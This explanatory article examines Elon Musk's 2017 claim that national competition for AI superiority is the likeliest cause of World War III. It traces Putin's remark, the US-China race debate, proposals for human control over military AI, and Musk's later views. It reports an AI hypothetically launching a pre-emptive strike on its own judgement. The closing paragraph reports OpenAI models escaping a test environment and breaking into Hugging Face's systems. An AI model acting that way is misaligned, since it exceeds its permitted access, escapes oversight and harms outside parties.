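# Elon Musk's 2017 warning that national competition over AI would most likely cause World War III

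## What Putin and Musk said in September 2017

On 4 September 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in artificial intelligence (AI) was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. He was responding to Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, who had told schoolchildren three days earlier that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Both remarks are now often quoted in arguments about the AI race, the competition between states, and between their companies, to have the most capable AI. Musk did not say what he meant by World War III, but here it means a war in which several great powers fight each other directly.

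### Putin's open lesson

On 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge that starts the Russian school year, Putin held a televised "open lesson" for pupils across the country from Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. It lasted 45 minutes and reached more than a million people, according to *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, a report by Russia's state-funded international broadcaster RT. Putin talked about AI as well as space, medicine and the human brain.

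The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) transcribes only Putin's opening remarks, which do not include the sentence about AI. In those remarks, he told the pupils that competition "is always strong", that some countries had larger populations and more advanced technology than Russia, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

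English readers depend on news reports for Putin's sentence about AI. RT published a translation, and versions also appeared in the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) and on the American news site GantNews. *Russia's President Putin* (Venkatesan M, 2017) reposted another version from an English-language wire report.

| Report | On the leader in AI | On a monopoly |
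|---|---|---|
| RT | "Whoever becomes the leader" in AI will become "the ruler of the world" | He would not like to see anyone "monopolize" the field |
| Associated Press | "the one who becomes the leader" will be "the ruler of the world" | "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" |
| GantNews | Same words as RT | Better to keep it out of any one "pair of hands" |
| Venkatesan M | "the industry leader will rule the world" | Better to stop "any particular country" from getting one |

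The differences in wording hardly change the meaning, except as to who the leader might be. Musk wrote about nations, but Putin's "whoever" or "the one who" could equally mean a company or a person. Journalists specified a country in their headlines and paraphrases. Putin probably did mean a country, since he went on to say "if we become leaders" and had opened the lesson by talking about Russia's competitors abroad.

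The rest of what Putin said about AI is milder than the famous line. He objected to a monopoly and promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its know-how with the world "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today", as RT translated it. That promise is more limited than it seems, because Russia builds power reactors for other countries but does not give them nuclear weapons. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would, in the Associated Press translation, "have no other choice but to surrender". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule*, complained that "more excitable outlets" had presented these remarks as a Russian plan to take over the world with AI.

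François Hollande, then president of France, had already expressed this idea in March 2017, when he said that the nations that mastered AI would be "the powers of tomorrow", according to Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*. Putin did not seem to have a settled doctrine on AI. Three weeks after the lesson, while visiting the Russian technology company Yandex, he asked its head when AI would "eat us", according to Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*.

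### The thread, tweet by tweet

In this account, "the thread" means Musk's tweets of 4 September on AI and war and his replies to other users that day. It began with a link to James Vincent's article in The Verge, *Putin says the nation that leads in AI 'will be the ruler'*. Above the link Musk wrote "It begins", which *Elon Musk says competing for AI superiority will lead to World War* (Rivett, 2020) later quoted. Vincent's article included Putin's promise to share AI technology and his objection to a monopoly, and said that an AI arms race (rival states building up military strength in response to each other) need not be winner-takes-all. Musk therefore had access to the milder half of Putin's remarks in the article he linked to, whether or not he read it.

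In his next tweet, the one people remember, Musk named China and Russia and expected every country that was good at computer science to join them soon. He called "competition for AI superiority at national level" the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" ("imo" means "in my opinion"). Futurism (2017) reproduced this tweet along with the four that followed. Musk did not name the United States, although Vincent's article had described the US and China as the front-runners and explicitly excluded Russia.

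Musk then added that one of the AIs, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory".

Musk had been giving similar warnings all summer. In July 2017 he told the US National Governors Association that people would not know how to react to AI "until people see robots going down the street killing people", according to TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. That same month he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for government oversight, according to Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*. In August he and 116 other technology leaders signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. EWDN's *Putin to Russian students* quotes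 the signatories' warning of armed conflict "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". If they are right, a commander who wants to keep up has a reason to let machines decide, which might eventually lead to an AI striking first, as Musk described in his tweet.

Two of the replies concerned North Korea, which had tested its sixth and most powerful nuclear bomb the day before, on 3 September. Musk thought that a North Korean missile launch "would be suicide for their leadership", because South Korea, the United States and China would invade at once. He ranked the country low among threats to civilization, since it had "no entangling alliances that wd polarize world into war". He was wrong about the alliances, at least formally, because China and North Korea have had a mutual defence treaty since 1961. The reply is the closest Musk came to explaining how a world war starts. He seems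 to have had something like 1914 in mind, when alliances drew the large powers into a local quarrel.

In another reply, Musk wrote that governments "don't need to follow normal laws" and would obtain companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary".

### Three claims in one thread

Musk's tweets make three claims that need to be tested separately, though readers tend to treat them as one. He also stated them with different degrees of confidence. He called rivalry between states over AI the "most likely cause" of a world war, said an AI system "may" start the war on its own judgement, and said governments "will" seize the AI they need from private companies.

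Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Two governments could go to war over a lead in AI with human officers firing every shot. A faulty machine could launch one state's missiles at another when the two were not competing over AI. A government could send soldiers into an AI laboratory in peacetime without a war following.

Musk's claim that governments would seize AI from companies has one real connection to his warning about competition "at national level". In 2017 companies were building the leading AI systems, so such competition matters militarily only if the state can get what its companies have built. It could do so by seizure, contract or ordinary legislation. The seizure claim is also the only one of the three that can be checked without a war. Its weak point is the word "gunpoint". Most governments can already compel a company by statute, and Musk seems to have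 meant something beyond that, since he contrasted it with "normal laws".

In the study of war, a "pre-emptive strike", the phrase Musk used, is an attack by a side that believes the enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's assault on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. This differs from a preventive war, which a state begins because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was a single raid, but it followed preventive reasoning, since Iraq was not about to attack and an Iraqi nuclear bomb might have been years away.

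The AI in Musk's tweet attacks because attacking gives it the best odds of winning. The label "pre-emptive" fits loosely at best, because the AI could attack for that reason even if the enemy were not about to strike. A preventive motive arises more readily in an AI race. If Putin's sentence is literally true and the leader in AI will rule the world, the state in second place may do better to fight now than to wait and be ruled. His promise to share the technology would weaken that motive only if the rival believed him.

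The distinction affects how the danger could be reduced. A government that fears an attack in the next hour needs reliable warning systems and a telephone line to its rival's capital. Those do little for a government that fears where its rival will stand in five years. Such a government would want limits it could verify, or a credible share in the technology.

### What "most likely cause" leaves open

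Musk claimed that rivalry over AI was more likely to cause a world war than any other single cause. He did not say how likely a world war was, and his claim could be true whether the chance of one over a given period was close to zero or close to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world war over the period is 10%. AI rivalry accounts for 3 percentage points of that, a conflict over Taiwan for 2.5, a clash between Russia and NATO for 2.5, and a Middle Eastern war that draws in the great powers for the remaining 2. AI rivalry is then the most likely single cause, as Musk wrote, but 70% of the risk comes from the other causes. If every number were a hundred times smaller, the chance of a world war would be only 0.1%, and AI rivalry would still rank first. Someone who expects war and someone who thinks it almost impossible could therefore both agree with Musk. The headline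 on Rivett's article, in which competition over AI "will lead to" World War 3, turned Musk's ranking of causes into a prediction he had not made.

The ranking also depends on how one groups the causes. If Taiwan and the Russia–NATO clash are grouped as "territorial disputes", that category has 5 points to AI's 3. Musk's claim is then false, although only the labels in the imagined world have changed. Musk did not list the causes he was comparing.

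He also gave no date. His claim is a conditional forecast that people can check only if a world war happens, so decades of peace would not refute it. A world war might not refute it either. Even if Musk's ranking is correct, as in the numbers above, there is a 70% chance that the war, if it comes, has some other cause. If he had said "30% of the risk", a forecaster could at least score him. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the thing occurred, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. Musk would get 0.49 if AI rivalry turned out to be the cause and 0.09 if it did not. But such scores are meaningful only as an average over many forecasts, and world wars are too rare for that.

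The example also treated Taiwan and AI rivalry as separate causes, but they overlap. China claims the island as its territory and the United States arms it, and both did so long before the AI race. But Taiwan's factories also make most of the world's most advanced chips, which the leading AI systems need. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, it would be unclear whether to attribute the war to the territorial dispute or to AI rivalry.

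A natural test of whether a factor caused a war is whether the war would have happened without it. Suppose that 1.5 of Taiwan's 2.5 points are wars that would not have happened without the contest over chips. A historian who attributes those to AI rivalry gives AI 4.5 points and Taiwan 1, which makes Musk's warning look better than before. Another historian might argue that 1 of AI's original 3 points is a war over Taiwan that would never have begun without the old dispute about sovereignty. Taiwan then has 3.5 points and AI has 2, which also puts AI behind the Russia–NATO clash. A third might count every war under each cause it depended on, so that the total exceeds the original 10%. All three could agree on every fact about how the war began and still disagree about whether Musk had been right.

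## How the warning was received and used in debates about the United States and China

### The first weeks

Some early reports compared Musk's warning with the danger from North Korea. SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017) contrasted AI with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un as the likely cause of a new war, and described the tweet as Musk's "latest bout of scaremongering". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says Competing for the Best AI Could Lead to World* called him a "chronic doomsday worrywart". Fast Company was kinder, calling Musk a "techno-provocateur" but saying that plenty of people shared his view of AI. When a follower complained about the gloom, Musk apologised and admitted, "I was depressing myself too".

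*Elon Musk Says Robots Will Trigger WWIII* (2017), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, misquoted Musk's tweet, replacing AI "superiority" with "security". Its headline also included an expert's reply, "Not On Their Own". The reply addresses Musk's remark about an AI striking first, but not his main claim, which was about states.

Few named people in the AI industry seem to have answered the thread. Journalists instead cited Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, who in July had called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible". Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited, and The Express Tribune's *AI can trigger World War III* (2017) presented the tweet as a continuation of that quarrel. But Zuckerberg had objected to talk of AI doom in general, weeks before Musk wrote about competition between nations.

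The closest thing to a reply from industry came on 4 October on the company blog of SAS (2017), which sells data-analysis software and AI. The blogger quoted the tweet and complained that such comments "raise panic about technology and war with reckless abandon" while hiding what the technology could improve. This objection concerns the warning's effect on the public and leaves open whether Musk was right.

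Defence analysts were more interested in the warning. On 26 September 2017 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced its podcast *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* by quoting Putin and Musk side by side and asking whether an AI arms race was coming. *The rise of AI is sparking an international arms race*, an article from the same month reposted by gotcha!, opens with the same two quotations.

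### From Russia to China

Putin was talking to Russian children about Russia, but people now mostly apply his sentence to the United States and China. That was easy to do because he said "whoever" rather than naming a country, and Musk named China first and Russia second in his tweet. American readers also had reason to think of China that summer, because in July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, had published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to that plan, without mentioning Putin or Musk.

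Within days of Putin's lesson, WIRED's *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opened with his words and applied them to the great powers in general. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with them, and credited Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* applies them to "the US and China in particular".

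The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Browne's CNBC report of the tweet, *Elon Musk says global race for AI will be the most likely*. Jack Ma, the Chinese founder of the online retailer Alibaba, had linked technology to a third world war before Musk did. On 21 June 2017 he told CNBC in Detroit that "the third technology revolution may cause the Third World War" (Segarra, 2017). According to The Independent, Ma argued that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War and the second had caused the Second World War. He repeated the argument at Davos in January 2019, according to Retail Gazette's *Alibaba’s Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019).

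Sabin contrasted Ma with Musk because Ma feared that the pain of mass job losses, rather than machines turning on people, could lead to war. Ma wanted governments to "move fast" and educate their populations. His link to World War I is loose, since the industrial revolution began more than a century before 1914. Ma was also a businessman speaking to an American broadcaster, so his warning is weak evidence of the Chinese government's views.

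### The race is real and must be won

On 5 September 2017, the day after the thread, the American defence analyst Gregory Allen endorsed both men in CNN's *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world* (2017). Allen's text is more careful than the headline. He expected AI to change military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had, and wrote that national security leaders in several countries increasingly shared Putin's view. But he called Musk "correct" only in that each country was pursuing AI superiority and that "this pursuit brings new risks". Those claims are compatible with a world war over AI being very unlikely.

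The case for winning also depends on the claim that coming second is dangerous if AI matters that much to military power. American officials of both parties have accepted that claim. Transformer reports that a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in 2021 for the Pentagon to increase its spending on AI fivefold. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. One motive was the belief, close to a literal reading of Putin's sentence, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work) would gain an irreversible lead.

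The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", by claiming that America was racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reject this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and quote several people who accept it. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would be behind "everywhere".

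Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). By September he had shortened this to "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

The best argument for this position is that an American pause would not stop China, which leaves a choice between racing and letting a one-party state lead. An American lead might also keep the peace. Even Scharre (2021), who criticizes talk of an AI race, grants in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that making a rival less secure can sometimes deter it from aggression. By that reasoning, Musk was wrong about the source of the danger, because a major war becomes more likely if the United States falls behind.

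Supporters of the AI race disagree about what winning means. Many of Biden's officials took it to mean reaching AGI first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to market share. The difference matters for Musk's warning because a government that loses sales of chips and software has little reason to start a war, while one that expects to be permanently subordinate to a rival has a motive to strike first, as Putin's sentence implies.

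### The race is real and needs agreed limits

Other writers accept that the two countries will go on competing, but want rules to keep an accident from becoming a war. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals, modelled partly on nuclear arms control, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The two published their proposals in September 2026, shortly before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants an agreed definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different amounts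 of machine autonomy.

Jiang worries about a chain of automatic responses. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and reacts. The other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. He proposes a military hotline, over which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

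A practical objection to a hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that they refused to take American calls during the spy-balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An AI incident might leave only minutes, so a hotline would need people at both ends with permission to speak before their leaders have decided anything.

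Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, makes a more modest proposal from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She shares the fear that a false warning or an unintended cyber operation could look deliberate and bring retaliation, but she does not expect talks to end the rivalry. A paper from the centre likewise concedes that "no major power wants to fall behind".

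AsiaOne reports statements by two Chinese officials on military AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Three months earlier, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

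Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins," also agreed with Xi that September to discuss AI's dangers. Lonergan writes that in their accounts of the meeting, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, while China affirmed that AI must stay under human control. She does not count this as arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of AI power. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to make themselves easier to understand.

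Proposals differ on how far such agreements should go. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want only an exchange of technical practice. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and proposes that the two governments define the kind of threat that should make them slow frontier development. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls for a strong international agreement to end "reckless competition".

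The hardest disagreement is over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep American export controls out of the talks. China argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Xiao asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Most of the proposals focus on accidents instead, so they do little to address the motive for a preventive war.

### Talk of a race is misleading, or helps to create one

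Ten weeks after the thread, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) completed *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which separates the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. They discuss the danger that developers will neglect safety and that conflict will become more likely. Their distinction means that talk of a race could do harm before any race exists, a possibility Musk did not consider.

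Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. He used a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who applied the term "arms race" only when rivals' military spending grew abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year compared with the usual 4 or 5%. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

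Later figures complicate this only a little. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request, apparently a narrower count, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, but Wallace's test concerns total military spending, which these sums barely affect. Scharre's argument also does not refute Musk, who tweeted about "competition for AI superiority" and did not mention an arms race.

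Scharre shares much of Musk's concern. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. If one army automates its decisions to gain speed, its rivals feel they must do the same, until events move faster than any commander can follow. A government in a hurry may also skip tests. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that went on to cause a crash in 2000, killing 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which is a much weaker pressure than fear of a rival. Scharre therefore advises governments not to proclaim an "AI arms race", because that may encourage others to take the same shortcuts.

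Other critics thought that Americans were exaggerating China's strength. In November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who expected China to match or overtake the United States. Their review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, noted that Google results for "AI arms race" had grown from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000. They replied to Lee that data about Chinese shoppers would not help much with military problems, and that a Chinese semiconductor fund announced at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion. They feared that inflated claims would make both countries treat AI as a contest that only one could win.

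Their scepticism has proved partly correct. They quoted Schmidt's forecast that China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025, which did not come true. But Xiao writes that Silicon Valley was shocked in 2026 by how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the best American systems.

Arbel and Tokson dispute the metaphor of a race because AI development has no finish line. Knowledge also spreads to rivals. OpenAI kept its method quiet when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A permanent military victory would require disabling the other country by conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. A state that saw this coming might decide that a pre-emptive strike offered better odds than waiting. Arbel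 and Tokson do not mention Musk, but this argument is very close to his warning.

They acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft, where success depends on factories and hard-won skill. AI that improves itself is a harder case for them, because a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that, but if they are wrong, the race could have a lasting winner.

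Heather Roff, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), thought that describing technological competition in military terms could lead to policies that made "actual conflict" more likely. The Cambridge essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also warn that the arms race framing can be self-fulfilling. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better than an arms race.

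Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it is direct evidence of how the effect would work. The article, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, also stresses the commercial motive. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money, which one official decided was a sales pitch. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, adds that AI companies blame China for their haste when the fiercest pressure comes from each other.

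China's own conduct is the weak point in the argument that talk of a race helped create one. Transformer notes that Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI. But China's latest five-year plan, as Lonergan quotes it, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Chen's article treats AI as central to war. Even if the race began partly as talk, the two countries are still competing. Avoiding the word "race" might have helped in 2017, but after years of export controls and threatened sanctions, neither government would trust the other just for dropping it.

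### The warning draws attention from nearer harms

Another objection is that talk of world war distracts from the everyday damage AI does. Pham (2018), in *Control AI now or brace for nightmare future, experts warn*, set Musk's "dire warning" beside a milder one from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spoke of "day-to-day hazards from the misuse of AI". Pham drew that contrast, however, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was promoting a report that OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded, also backed. He had also just written about races and conflict himself. Scharre made a related point in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" because the real threat would come from humans. This argument counts against Musk's idea of an AI starting the war, but does not rule out the danger of rivalry between states.

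The objection is more convincing when applied to people who want to beat China in the race. In 2018 senators questioned Zuckerberg after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". Arbel and Tokson record that supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws later used the same argument. In both cases people cited competition with China to resist rules about domestic harms. The objection applies less well to Musk, because his tweet did not call for fewer rules and he had spent that summer asking for government oversight.

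### Who quotes whom

Putin's sentence seems to have been quoted more widely than Musk's, but the table covers too few texts from this debate to measure how often each appears.

| Text | Musk's tweet | Putin's line |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2017 | Quoted | Quoted |
| CNAS, 2017 | Quoted | Quoted |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2018 | Absent | Absent |
| Scharre, 2021 | Absent from the main text | Absent from the main text |
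| Arbel and Tokson, 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| AsiaOne, 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Xiao, 2026 | Absent | Absent |

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's abstract mentions neither man. Most of the later texts share Musk's theme without crediting him, so they are poor evidence that he influenced the debate. People were already worried about an AI arms race when he tweeted. Scharre begins with an open letter on the subject that AI researchers signed in 2015.

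Putin's line probably lasted because people who want to win the AI race can use it as proof that rivals are racing, while people who want limits can use it to show where racing leads. In *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the American air force officer Emanuel Prodan applies Putin's words to the United States and China and argues for cooperation. He writes that without agreed rules, the winner will rule the world, but "there just might not be much left to rule". He mentions Musk only in a list of people who have warned about AI.

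## How Musk's own position changed

Since 2017 Musk has named other possible causes of a world war and founded his own AI company. He does not seem to have repeated or withdrawn the tweet's claim that national competition over AI was the most likely cause, so readers have to infer from his later statements how much he still believes it.

### What would start a world war

On 3 October 2022, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Musk proposed peace terms on Twitter. The United Nations would supervise new votes in the regions Russia had annexed, Crimea would formally belong to Russia, and Ukraine would stay neutral. *Elon Musk supports Russia keeping Crimea* (Bove, 2022) reports that he thought nuclear escalation possible but unlikely. Two weeks later he described how it might happen. Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons rather than lose Crimea, and if the West answered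 in kind, "they will nuke us and then we have WW3".

For this scenario to lead to world war, Ukraine has to be about to retake Crimea, Russia has to use a nuclear weapon, and the West has to reply with one. Musk was certain only of the second step. Someone who shares that certainty, but gives the first step a 10% chance and the third a 20% chance, would put the chance of world war by this route at 2%. AI rivalry could easily be a more likely cause than that, so the Crimea tweets are compatible with the one from 2017.

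Musk's remarks in 2023 are harder to reconcile with his 2017 warning. On 23 October, in a live audio discussion hosted by David Sacks, later Trump's AI adviser, he said that "we are sleepwalking our way into World War III". *Elon Musk fears the West is foolishly 'sleepwalking'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports his argument that Western sanctions had driven Russia towards China, and that the two suited each other in wartime because Russia had raw materials and China had factories. The great powers had also stopped talking properly, so each might suspect the other of preparing an attack. That suspicion leads to pre-emptive strikes in the strict sense, and in this account it arises without AI. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk says 'We are sleepwalking our way into World War III'* adds that he spoke of "an axis of immense power against the west".

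Musk's idea of how a local war becomes a world war had hardly changed. In 2017 he had ranked North Korea low because it had no alliances that would divide the world, and in 2023 he thought he saw such an alliance forming. But the cause was now different. He said the world was sleepwalking into a war "with one foolish decision after the other", meaning decisions about Ukraine, which comes close to naming the most likely cause. He was arguing for a ceasefire, so he may have stressed the danger at hand, but the remark reads more like a replacement for the 2017 ranking than an addition to it. He still feared AI. A month earlier he had told American senators that it could destroy civilization, according to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*.

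In December 2025 Musk replied to a user of X (formerly Twitter) who had suggested that governments were bad because nuclear weapons prevented wars between major powers. "War is inevitable. 5 years, 10 at most," he wrote. NDTV's *Inevitable* reported this as a prediction of world war. Musk wrote only "War", but NDTV's reading is fair because the post he was answering was about wars between major powers. Users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, what he had meant. Its answer listed Taiwan, Ukraine and civil wars in Europe, but not rivalry over AI. The answer was a guess based on Musk's earlier statements, and Musk himself gave no cause.

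The reply gave a probability and a date, which the 2017 tweet did not, but it left out the cause. The two statements are compatible and together would imply a war between major powers by the end of 2035, most likely over AI, but Musk has not combined them. Unlike the 2017 tweet, the reply can be proved wrong. Taken literally, "inevitable" is a forecast of 100%, which would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, if December 2035 passed without such a war.

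Seven months later he sounded much less certain. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview published on 23 July, he said the most likely outcome by 2036 was "amazing abundance", unless a "global thermonuclear war" or something similar prevented it. He could hardly have said this if he still thought a great-power war was certain by then. He also treated World War III as an outside event that might interrupt the progress of AI, whereas in 2017 he had thought competition over AI would most likely cause it. He still wanted Ukraine to make concessions, but the reason he gave was the number of soldiers dying along a front that barely moved.

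### From critic to competitor

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He registered xAI the same month. That June, after a visit to Beijing, he said he had discussed AI's risks with senior Chinese officials and expected China to regulate the technology. China issued rules for generative AI that summer, though its regulator had published a draft in April, before his visit.

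xAI then became a military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Musk had predicted in 2017 that governments would take companies' AI at gunpoint, but his own company sold it. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also runs Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine uses in its defence. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he described working with the Ukrainian government on a list of approved terminals, because Russian forces had smuggled some in and used them for attacks.

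Musk first talked at length about who would win the AI race in a podcast with Senator Ted Cruz, which premiered on 17 March 2025. Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Musk did not object to a race. He said America was "likely to win", and that the result would then depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips (The Singju Post, 2025). Almost all the advanced factories were in Taiwan, and he thought the United States was doing too little to build its own. The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) repeated these remarks eighteen months later without dating them, so they can look as if he made them in September 2026.

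The Cruz interview is the closest Musk has come since 2017 to connecting the AI race with a war. If he is right about the factories, the United States and China have a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. But when Cruz asked what would happen if China invaded, Musk talked about the supply of chips. He did not say whether the United States would fight, or whether the race made an invasion more likely.

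By July 2026 Musk was less confident about America. He told The Economist there was "a good chance" that Chinese companies would lead at some point, since they were already doing well with few chips. He said China generated more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined, and was closer than most people realised to making its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because a ban would not stop China from leading.

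None of this seemed to alarm Musk. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* found him much less worried about Chinese laboratories than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anyone who took Putin's statement literally would fear a Chinese lead. Musk may think the statement is out of date, because he also said that humans were unlikely to be in charge of anything in ten years, in which case no country would rule the world. He also has a business reason to be calm, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai.

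Musk wanted something short of joint regulation from the two countries. Leading companies, including Chinese ones, would get a week or two to test each other's new models before release. If a developer ignored a danger that its rivals had found, those rivals would alert the American or Chinese government, which could then restrict the model. He compared this to the American film industry rating its own films. He argued that rivals understand the technology better than officials do and have every incentive to report a fault.

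A weakness of Musk's peer review proposal is that rival labs also have an incentive to invent problems, because a false alarm would delay a competitor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, in which six American companies share information about threats. The forum's members do not show each other unreleased models, so Musk was proposing closer cooperation than exists in a group his company had not joined.

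### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI able to improve itself would advance faster than its developers' ability to control it. He wanted more time between major advances, not a halt, so that developers could evaluate each new model properly (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk agreed within hours, in words that Bates (2026) used as a headline, *'Dario is right'*.

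In July he had said that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that perhaps nobody should press a stop button even if one existed. Slowing down is different from stopping, so he did not strictly contradict himself, but his emphasis had changed considerably in under two months. One possible reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed a day or two after he recorded the July interview, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei's essay cited that incident.

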